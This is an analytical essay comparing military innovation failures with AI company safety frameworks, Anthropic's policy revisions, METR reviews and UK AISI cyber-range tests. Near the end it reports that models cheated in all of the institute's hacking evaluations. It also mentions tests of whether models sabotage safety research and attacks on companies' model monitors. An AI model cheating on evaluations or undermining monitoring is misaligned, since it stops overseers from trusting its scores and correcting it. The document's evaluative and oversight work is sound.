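The Navy could have tested all this in peacetime by firing at old ships. In 1926, engineers fired two live torpedoes with an early version of the exploder at a retired submarine, and one passed underneath without going off. They fired no more live torpedoes before the war. Each torpedo cost about $10,000, and the Bureau of Ordnance, which designed them, did not want to blow them up. The head of the Navy once offered an old destroyer as a target, but he would not allow a live warhead and wanted the bureau to pay for raising the ship if a torpedo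 sank it by accident. The bureau declined. Its practice shots used lighter heads than the real ones, so they did not show how deep a live torpedo would run.

In December 1941, the submarine Sargo fired 13 torpedoes without a hit, and its captain broke radio silence to question the weapon. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance blamed such failures on poor aim and maintenance. In June 1942, Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines in Western Australia, had a crew fire torpedoes through a fishing net. A torpedo set to run at ten feet cut the net at 25 feet. The bureau objected that the crew had not balanced the torpedoes properly. Lockwood repeated the test, and Admiral King pressed the bureau to run its own. On 1 August, the bureau admitted that the torpedoes ran about ten feet too deep.

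The torpedoes had two more faults, each hidden by the one before it. While torpedoes ran too deep, nobody could tell whether the magnetic exploder worked. Once they ran at the right depth, captains saw many of them explode too early. When Nimitz ordered his submarines to switch off the magnetic exploder, they had to rely on the firing pin, which often jammed. On 24 July 1943 the Tinosa fired 15 torpedoes at a huge Japanese tanker, most of them after the tanker had stopped. Eleven hit without exploding. Captains trained to hit ships squarely, and those hits were the most likely to crush the pin's mechanism.

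| Fault | Correction | Time since the US entered the war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ran too deep | Bureau admitted the fault, August 1942, and crews adjusted the setting | Nearly 8 months |
| Magnetic exploder went off early or not at all | Nimitz had it switched off, June 1943 | Over 18 months |
| Firing pin jammed | Workshops at Pearl Harbor made a lighter pin, September 1943 | Nearly 22 months |

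Submarines based in Australia kept the magnetic exploder for about six months longer, because their new commander, Ralph Christie, had helped develop it. The repairs were quick. Lockwood, by then at Pearl Harbor, had torpedoes fired at a cliff in Hawaii at the end of August 1943 and dummy warheads dropped from a crane, and submarines were sailing with the new pin a month later. It took most of the 22 months to establish that the torpedo was at fault. The bureau had designed it, decided how to test it and judged the complaints, so captains had nobody independent to appeal to. Lockwood's tests needed only a net, a cliff and a crane, and the bureau could have done them in the 1930s.

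### Kuo's theory of harmful innovation

The Mark 14's designers tested too little. *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation* (Kuo, 2021) describes a force that held tests but drew the wrong conclusions from them. Kendrick Kuo, a political scientist who published a later version of the argument as *Dangerous Changes* (2022), points out that most research treats military innovation as an improvement almost by definition. He argues that innovation creates a new capability but also destroys old ones, so a force gets weaker if it loses more capability than it gains.

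He thinks this is most likely when a force's commitments grow while its money and manpower shrink, which he calls a "wicked mismatch". Its officers start to doubt that they can do their job, so they listen to radical proposals that promise to do more with less. They interpret thin evidence generously and rush the new method into use. With no spare money, they pay for it by cutting older methods before they know the new one works. In war, the new method cannot win alone, the enemy exploits the gaps left by the cuts, and the force has to relearn what it gave up.

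Kuo's main case is the British army. After 1918 it had to police the largest empire Britain had ever held while also guaranteeing borders in Europe. Within two years of the armistice it shrank from 3.5 million men to 350,000. In the 1920s J. F. C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart, the best-known advocates of tanks, argued that fast, almost all-tank forces could win battles with little help from infantry or artillery. They also promised that such forces would be cheaper and work equally well in Europe and the colonies.

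The army tried the idea three times. In 1927, its new mechanised brigade faced an infantry division and cavalry on horses, and lost the race for high ground when the infantry marched overnight. In 1928, much the same infantry division, this time with some tanks and armoured cars, fought the armoured force and a cavalry brigade to a standstill. In 1934, a tank brigade with supporting troops had three days to break through and destroy an infantry division's supply and command centres. The infantry got behind the tank brigade, blocked its retreat with mines and anti-tank guns, and won.

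These were honest exercises. General John Burnett-Stuart, who directed the manoeuvres, said he had planned the 1928 ones to show the armoured force's limits. But the advocates had an explanation for each result. They said the force had the wrong vehicles, which was partly true. They said umpires made anti-tank guns too powerful, since the flags that stood for guns were "cheap to provide and easy to wave". After 1934, the Royal Tank Corps blamed the commander. The US Navy's war gamers had also looked past the limits of existing equipment, and they were right to. But the British advocates expected tanks to improve and took too little account of better anti-tank guns.

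The British army's last pre-war design for an armoured division had one infantry battalion, but four later became standard. In North Africa in 1941 and 1942, British tanks repeatedly charged German anti-tank guns without artillery to suppress them. Infantry commanders had come to depend on tanks for protection and insisted on having them close by, which scattered the tanks before battle. The British usually had more tanks, guns and infantry than their enemy but lost most of the battles from March 1941 to June 1942.

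The British began to recover in July 1942 at El Alamein in Egypt, by concentrating their artillery and giving the infantry more anti-tank guns. General Bernard Montgomery took command and spent nearly two months retraining the army in methods much like those of 1918. His attack in October lasted 12 days and his army suffered 13,110 casualties, close to his forecast of 10 to 12 days and 13,000 casualties.

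### Other explanations for the British defeats

Kuo argues that a shortage of money does not explain the failure on its own, because the German army had even less experience with tanks but kept them working closely with infantry and artillery. Technology cannot explain the difference either, because it was similar on both sides. Kuo also disagrees with historians who blame old-fashioned cavalry officers and regiments that would not cooperate. He says that every head of the army between the wars accepted mechanisation, and that most cavalry officers tried to make it work once they had to give up their horses.

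Other writers blame the army for forgetting the lessons of 1918. *Victory to Defeat*, a history of the British army from 1918 to 1940, criticises the army's failure to think, learn and adapt, and a review by The Tides of History describes the army as burying lessons it had learned in combat. This criticism fits Kuo's account, because the army could neglect those lessons while embracing a radical idea, and the neglect made the idea easier to believe.

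The 1942 recovery is also less clear evidence than Kuo suggests. By October the British had new American Sherman tanks, and the Germans were very short of fuel. But the defence had improved in July, before the Shermans arrived, and the British had lost earlier despite superior numbers. Better cooperation was probably an important cause, though nobody can say how much of the victory it explains.

Kuo's comparison with Germany is a bigger problem. In the 1920s the small German army faced France and Poland, a position that looks at least as desperate as Britain's. Kuo says the army was not in crisis because it expected to rearm and the government shared its aims. That may be true, but then his theory depends on how officers feel as well as on budgets and commitments, which makes it hard to apply in advance. He also says the German case is not a direct test of the theory.

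The Germans' handling of their own radical ideas is more telling. They considered using guerrillas to delay an invasion, but dropped the idea after it failed in exercises between 1927 and 1929, just when the British were explaining away the results of their own exercises. Kuo attributes the difference to the pressure on each army. It could also come from the German habit of taking criticism seriously.

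Nobody knows how common harmful innovation is. Stephen Rosen searched for clear cases in the US armed forces and found none, only failures to innovate. Kuo's dissertation, *Military Magic*, extends the theory to American air forces before the Korean War and to two reorganisations of the US Army, and George Mason University's *When a Military Innovates, Is It Always an Improvement?* (2025) describes a book he was finishing on the subject. Tuck (2023) uses the British case to argue that armies are too attracted to novelty. He cites the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, who found that people managing complex problems did better when they made fewer changes and asked "why" more often. Dörner's finding is a reason to test changes carefully, but not to make fewer of them when the old method is already failing.

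### Early signs

All these forces had a warning long before they changed course.

| Mistake | Early sign | When practice changed | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unescorted daylight bombing | British fighters defeat German daylight raids, 1940 | October 1943 | About 3 years |
| Mark 14 torpedo | One of two live shots fails, 1926 | August 1942 to September 1943 | 16 to 17 years |
| Forces made up almost entirely of tanks | Mechanised brigade fails against infantry and cavalry, 1927 | July to October 1942 | About 15 years |

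American airmen could not have tested their whole theory in peacetime, but they could have written down its assumptions and which results in someone else's war would count against it. If they had listed heavy losses among unescorted daylight bombers, they would have had to explain in 1940 why they were keeping the theory. Because they had listed nothing, they could decide afterward that the battle was irrelevant. A limit on losses, set before August 1943, might also have stopped the second Schweinfurt raid.

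The sign of trouble with the torpedo was a missing test record. An inspector who knew nothing about magnetism could have asked when the Navy had last fired one with a live warhead at a real hull, and what had happened. In 1941 the Navy would have had to answer that it had never done so with a Mark 14, and that half the shots with the early exploder had failed. That answer would have made the cost of a test look small.

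The British army had plenty of test results. The warning sign was that its tank forces kept falling short in ways that critics had predicted, while supporters gave a different excuse each time, any one of which might have been right. The army could also have listed what infantry and artillery did for tanks in 1918 and asked who would do each job in the new division. Nobody had a good answer for who would suppress anti-tank guns. Fortunately, many senior officers had fought in 1918 and remembered the old methods. If the army had waited another 20 years, it would have had to reinvent them.

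## Company safety frameworks and their revisions

AI companies have tried to commit themselves in advance by stating, in safety frameworks, what they will do if their models become dangerous in particular ways.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the four usual parts: thresholds, evaluations, safeguards and a rule for changing the document. One threshold is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of causing a catastrophe. Anthropic's staff test whether a model can do this. If it can, Anthropic promises safeguards, including filters on the model's answers, payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes to the policy, the board approves them,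 and Anthropic publishes the new version by the day it takes effect.

An if-then plan works the same way whether an ability arrives next year or in ten years, which is useful in a field where forecasts of dates have been poor. Someone still has to guess which abilities will matter, and because safeguards take time to build, the company has to notice that a threshold is near before a model crosses it.

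### Anthropic's nine versions

Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 and the ninth, which is the current one, in July 2026. The first version defined capability levels and the protections each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level.

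After a year, Anthropic checked whether it had followed its own policy, and its page of policy updates lists four shortfalls (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced some tests of how well models act on their own without updating the policy. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and in one area the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this had added much risk and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking.

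The second version, in October 2024, was accordingly looser. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, because fixed tests could miss new dangers and its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Instead, staff had to argue each time that a model was still well short of the thresholds. The company also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than well. The first version had planned for stronger protections once a model could survive and copy itself without human help. Under the second, that ability would lead only to more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought the level it had first chosen was dangerous enough to require the protections.

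In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its entire safety framework. The new version separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic said it could not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, because if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

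The rewrite also added new duties. Anthropic now publishes safety goals and grades itself on them, and every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models. It also made promises that apply once it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research. It will delay as needed to make a strong safety case if no rival is close behind, and it will also delay if every rival with such a model has strong protections and its own are weaker. These promises don't cover the most likely case in a race, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case.

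The other six revisions were smaller.

| Revision | Main change | Anthropic's reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before reaching it, and added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main weapons danger came from large numbers of users |
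| 2 April 2026 | AI research threshold means doubling the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| 29 April 2026 | A trust that oversees the company can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | None in the changelog |
| 26 May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To match the danger more closely |
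| 8 July 2026 | Narrower AI research threshold, and a duty to disclose when a public report has redactions | AI progress that was steady or slowing should not count as runaway acceleration |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have frameworks built on the same logic. OpenAI rates capabilities as High or Critical. Under its April 2025 revision, a model with a High capability needs safeguards before release, and a model with a Critical capability also needs them during development. Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, with earlier alerts that a model is getting close to one. It added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind warned in 2025 that its adherence might depend on whether others did the same.

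### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in 2024 because AI that speeds up its own development could advance faster than the company can test it for other dangers. The current version is met if a set of models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI doubles the pace of AI progress.

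In Anthropic's example of the doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Twice that pace would fit two years of progress into one, for a gain of nine times nine, or 81-fold. The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

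In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out an earlier version of this threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The evaluator METR objected in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the argument in Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and published one review of the original and another that accounted for the expected changes.

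The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. SiliconANGLE reported that the company was "less confident" than before that it had not met the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It concluded that the public version had understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

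METR still rated the danger from the mid-July models as low, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold. But a reader told only that the factor was below two could have assumed it was 1.3, and would have had no reason to expect what happened in November.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced the change through the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened to it before. METR published its reviews on 5 November. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold,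 based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The frankest wording may have appeared in the prospectus because investors can sue over misleading statements there. If so, securities law contributed more to the disclosure than the safety framework did.

### Adaptation or prediction

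Anthropic's November decision was partly a prediction. Its framework applies if the company will "observe or expect" a doubling, and Anthropic relied on "expect." Zinner explains that the framework allows this because benchmark scores are lagging indicators. By the time they show faster progress, the research behind the new models is already finished. If scores on Epoch AI's index normally rise 14 points a year, a doubling adds little more than one extra point a month. Epoch has published scores two points apart for the same model, so it would take several months to tell a real doubling from noise.

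Using a forecast this way is safer than making the kind of point prediction Danzig warned about. If the doubling comes three months later than Anthropic expected, no plan fails. The company will have taken precautions early, which uses money and time but is easier to correct than taking them late.

The decision was also an adaptation, because Anthropic changed its assessment within three months of the August report, when it had newer models to study and METR had spent weeks examining its data. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, nearly four months before the company said so. The measurements could not show whether it had, since METR's own estimates of the acceleration ranged from well below two to well above it. Anthropic's best estimate was 1.97 and its limit was two, so the result depended mostly on whether uncertainty was counted for or against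 having crossed the threshold.

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could keep a model at the lower level of protection only if it was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A model with an estimate just below the threshold, such as 1.97, would probably not have qualified. Under the current version, the threshold is met when Anthropic determines that it is, so such an estimate does not trigger any action.

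Outsiders also cannot check the forecast later, because Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR said Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing some material, including forecasts of how future models would score. People learn to forecast better by checking old forecasts against what happened, so Anthropic could give METR a dated numerical forecast and let METR publish it a year later, when it would be less useful to competitors.

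It is unclear how much the decision changed. For a company at this threshold, the framework lists plans for ambitious security research, logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for trouble, and systematic checks on whether Claude is pursuing bad goals. It also calls for an internal team that finds more ways around the safeguards than outside bounty hunters do. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached a version of this last goal on 6 October, almost three months early, by building an automated system and comparing it with its bounty programmes for biological weapons filters. An if-then plan should prepare safeguards before a threshold is met, and at least one was partly ready by then.

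The rule on outside review is less well suited to a decision based on expectation. Anthropic must get an outside review when it concludes that a model has crossed the AI research threshold and the Risk Report covering that model is heavily redacted. In November, Anthropic said that the company had met the threshold but that its newest released model had not. Read literally, the rule might not yet require a review. Anthropic said that it was still evaluating the implications.

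### Learning or retreat

The main objection to these frameworks is that a company can weaken its promises just when they become burdensome. Critics can point to several of Anthropic's changes. It missed a three-month deadline by three days and then changed the deadline to six months. It removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covers eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. It narrowed the AI research threshold on 8 July, one week before the date used in the August report to assess the company against that threshold. It also made its promise to pause, the most demanding part of the 2023 version, conditional on what competitors do.

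Anthropic replies that fixed promises go out of date, and its first year under the framework supports this. In 2023 the company specified how much computing power to use when drawing out a model's abilities, and it later found that such methods could become obsolete as research advanced. The July change is also sensible, because if AI tools speed up research only enough to offset a slowdown elsewhere, progress stays steady and there is no runaway acceleration to prepare for. A company needs to be able to correct a badly drawn threshold, just as the US Navy needed to be able to revise its 1923 lessons about carriers before going to war.

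Both sides are right about some of the changes, so it helps to have a way to tell which ones reflect learning. A company that is learning should be able to publish its reasons some weeks before a change takes effect, point to evidence it did not have when it made the promise, and let an outsider review the change first. When it removes a safeguard, it should replace it with another that addresses the same danger. Anthropic's own rule allows it to publish on the day a change takes effect, and its changelog mentions no outside review before any of the changes below took effect. The changes differ more in whether Anthropic pointed to new evidence and whether it replaced the safeguards it removed.

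| Change | New evidence | Replacement safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full assessments every six months instead of three | A year of tests, some of them rushed | Partial: a fourfold rise in effective computing power also triggers an assessment |
| Security standard excludes sophisticated insiders | None cited, only an argument about where the danger lies | None |
| Promise to pause depends on competitors | None yet, only a forecast of how a race would go | Partial: Risk Reports, public goals and conditional promises |
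| Narrower AI research threshold | Problems that came up in discussion | None |

By these standards, the longer interval looks mostly like learning, and the insider exclusion looks like retreat. The February rewrite is harder to judge. Anthropic gave up its strongest promise because it expected rivals to do something that it admitted they had not done. But it also now publishes far more about its models than before, including the Risk Reports, without which METR would have had no public wording to criticise.

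Companies can also be more careful than their rules require. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November 2026, Anthropic delayed a model's release by six weeks and limited employees' use of it until it had better safeguards. The company also planned to try waiting two weeks before using its frontier models to train new ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes such steps by his company as voluntary and unilateral. They are evidence that Anthropic's leaders take the dangers seriously, but those leaders can end a voluntary delay whenever they change their minds.

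The chief executive and the safety officer also make the final decision on whether Anthropic's risk assessments are adequate. The company is therefore in much the same position as the Bureau of Ordnance, which designed the Mark 14 torpedo and judged the complaints about it. Outside reviewers help, but the terms of their access matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but did neither. For the later study of acceleration, METR had much better access and could disclose that redactions existed. Brinsa reports that the safety officer, Sam McCandlish, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and admitted that Anthropic's redactions made them harder to check. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much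 more than would be ideal."

### The gap between companies

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that these frameworks give each company clear triggers for deciding whether to release a model, but contain little about what companies, cloud providers and governments would do together if prevention failed. Mengesha finds no explicit triggers or response plans in the current frameworks for cases such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself, or a cyberattack that disables safety systems in biology laboratories.

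He attributes this mainly to incentives. A company that slows down or keeps emergency staff on standby bears the whole cost of a benefit that everyone shares. Uncertainty makes the problem worse. In experiments modelled on climate change, players who did not know exactly where a catastrophic threshold lay contributed too little to avoid it, even though they wanted to cooperate, because each doubted that the others would contribute.

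Other fields have partly solved this problem. Nuclear agencies share a standard scale for classifying incidents, and international health rules require countries to report outbreaks within a fixed time. Mengesha proposes a similar arrangement for AI, a registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, critical infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. Companies might also post bonds and lose the money if they failed to act when their own triggers were met.

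The filings would be useful even without the bonds. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions for its competitor-based promises apply, and a registry could supply some of that information. The bonds would be harder to run because someone would have to rule on whether a trigger had been met, and a company with a factor of 1.97 and money at stake would have reason to dispute the ruling.

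Mengesha may also overestimate the strength of each company's own framework. He says the frameworks include firm commitments to withhold models that lack the required safeguards, but this no longer describes Anthropic's framework well. The two weaknesses are connected, because Anthropic gave the lack of coordination as its reason for dropping the firmer commitment.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the accord was voluntary and covered internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*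 reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

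The accord is almost the reverse of a safety framework, because it sets deadlines for establishing oversight but doesn't specify what finding would oblige a company to act. It will therefore be hard to know whether a company is any safer, even though it will be easy to check whether it has complied by January. The shared deadlines reduce one of the problems Mengesha describes, since no company has to pay for auditors while its five main competitors go without. How much the auditors achieve will depend on whether they can see unreleased models and publish what they find.

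## The UK AI Security Institute's test ranges and government crisis exercises

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, already tests AI models before release and publishes some of the results. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in early 2025.

### Access, size and changing work

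The institute depends on companies agreeing to let it test their models. AISI says it began pre-release testing in the winter of 2023–24. It described its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary and has since announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

A company that grants access by choice also has a lot of control over the timing. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from Tuesday 10 to Friday 13 November 2026. OpenAI launched the model the following Tuesday, so a serious finding on the last day of testing would have left a weekend and a Monday to act on it.

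The government put £100 million into the taskforce that became the institute. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. In December 2025 the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) described the institute's testing team as the biggest of any government-backed AI body. By then, according to the institute, it had studied more than 30 advanced AI systems. Its staff include specialists in computer security, biology and social science, many of them from leading companies and universities.

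At first the institute mostly measured what models could do, often by asking them hundreds of questions and scoring the answers automatically. It now also examines the precautions companies take. In 2026 it attacked the systems AI companies use to monitor their own models, tested whether models would sabotage safety research, and set out the technical practices it thinks developers most urgently need. The institute and its partners have raised £27 million for outside research on making AI systems behave as intended.

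The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was also called an AI Safety Institute until 2025. The two bodies agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and that year they tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release. In July 2026 they found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. Joint tests are worse than separate ones at exposing an institute's mistakes, because both teams may share the same faulty setup.

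### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

The institute's hardest hacking tests use cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to attack on its own over many steps. It previously relied on capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. The talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* explains that these puzzles are too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and poorly represent the monitoring that defenders do.

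By March 2026, the institute had tested seven models on two ranges. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network, and its designers left a way in for models to find. No publicly released model had completed it. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, as The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* describes. By May, models had completed both ranges, the first range in six of ten attempts and the other in three, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

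The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The range had stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberate way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave the results for three OpenAI models.

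| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 (a fault cut a twelfth short) | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

With only a goal and no human help, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. The institute had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges.

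A setup error makes the results harder to interpret. It let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The models still had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold. The runs therefore show that the models could take over a well-defended network once inside, but not how often they would have got in.

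The network had automated defences, but no person or AI system watched for intruders and responded. Runs typically lasted 15 hours or more, which would have given a security team plenty of time to notice an intruder. The institute also switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, so the results do not apply to the version the public uses. Zorz adds that one Windows protection was off for technical reasons and that the software lacked recent updates. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, which gave the models less to navigate but also fewer ways in.

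These conditions limit how far the test's results apply to real companies, but they do not explain why Sol always failed on the same network where the Astra models always succeeded. Sol might have succeeded with more time or better instructions. The Astra models might also do better with larger budgets or a human helper, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) quotes the institute's view that its results are "a floor, not a ceiling".

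### How long a test stays useful

The Zero Energy test range took five months to design, build and secure, and models beat it the first time the institute used it. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The institute had already raised its forecasts several times that year.

A range is most useful when models succeed some of the time. The Last Ones reached that stage in April, when a success rate of three in ten showed that models were approaching reliable success but left room to measure improvement. On Zero Energy, results went from complete failure to complete success between one model and the next. The range can still show that a newer model is faster or cheaper, as it did for GPT-6.2 Astra, but it can no longer show how difficult a network the model could handle.

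The institute's trend estimates show how hard it is to build a range at the right level of difficulty. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models substantially exceeded both trends.

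If designers need five months to build a range and want it to last another six, they have to plan for 11 months of progress. On the November estimate, they should aim for tasks about 2.6 times as long as today's models can manage. On the February estimate, they should aim for about five times as long. A change in the forecast over three months therefore nearly doubled how hard the new range had to be, and the models then beat the new forecast too. (The length of a task is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to attack, so no designer could apply these figures exactly.)

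Limits on computing can also make a test misleading. The February estimate limited models to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that they read and write. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million. That limit would have stopped the run less than a twentieth of the way through, and the institute would have recorded a failure. In mid-2026 the institute found that raising such limits changes both how capable models appear and how fast they seem to be improving.

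Some other tests have stayed useful for longer because their makers sort the challenges by difficulty or keep replacing the questions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of challenges at four difficulty levels. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, success rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones, while neither model solved any at the top level. The test could therefore measure a large gain and still have room to measure further progress. The difficulty levels are imperfect, though, because both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, where success rose from 15 to 30 percent.

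OpenAI took the other approach with the ExploitBench test, on which GPT-6 Astra had scored 100 percent. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39 percent on a version made from software flaws found in the previous three months. A public institute could also always keep one version of its tests built from recent material. It would still need test ranges, since a model that can exploit a single flaw may not be able to take over a network.

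The institute can also make Zero Energy harder. It plans to run separate tests in which models start outside the network or from a foothold within it, which would correct the setup error. Adding a security team that responds to attacks would probably take less time than building another network, and would address the largest gap in the first test.

### What the results changed

According to the talk on cyber ranges, the results could inform safeguards and potentially guide regulation. So far the clearest responses to Zero Energy have come from OpenAI and the NCSC.

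OpenAI told The Guardian that the institute had tested a pre-launch version of the model, and that the company then released the model with tighter safeguards on risky cybersecurity help and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. OpenAI also rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety framework, and the institute said its results supported that rating. The institute's results may have influenced OpenAI's decisions, but OpenAI had its own evidence and could have planned the same safeguards anyway.

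NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published on the same day as the institute's results, told organisations to reassess their risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises NCSC's advice to IT teams as exposing less to the internet and installing security updates within hours. The advice came 18 days after the tests on GPT-6.2 Astra ended, which is very fast compared with the military cases, where spreading a lesson often took months. But thousands of organisations would still have to follow the advice for the lesson to spread fully.

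Attacks already happening were less advanced than those in the test. A week earlier, the NCSC had reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes its finding that none of the weaknesses involved were new. Attackers were using cheap open models and existing hacking software to work faster and at larger scale. An institute that looked only at the strongest models could miss these attacks, although much of the same advice helps against both kinds.

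Some sceptics think high test scores have also caused false alarms. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes their argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet its release did not cause a catastrophe. This is a weak reason to ignore such scores, because safeguards and defenders' precautions may have helped prevent a catastrophe.

### Dangers that nobody thought to test

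Critics often object that evaluations measure only known dangers. The institute chose to test hacking, so Zero Energy could not have revealed an unforeseen danger in another field.

An open-ended test within a field can produce results its designers did not expect. Zero Energy was built without a deliberate way in, so the models had to find their own, and the institute learned that they could do original security research. Staff can also discover unexpected behaviour by reading records of what models did during a test. In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Those tests were measuring skill, so the cheating was a separate finding about behaviour, and it was also a reason to doubt some of the scores.

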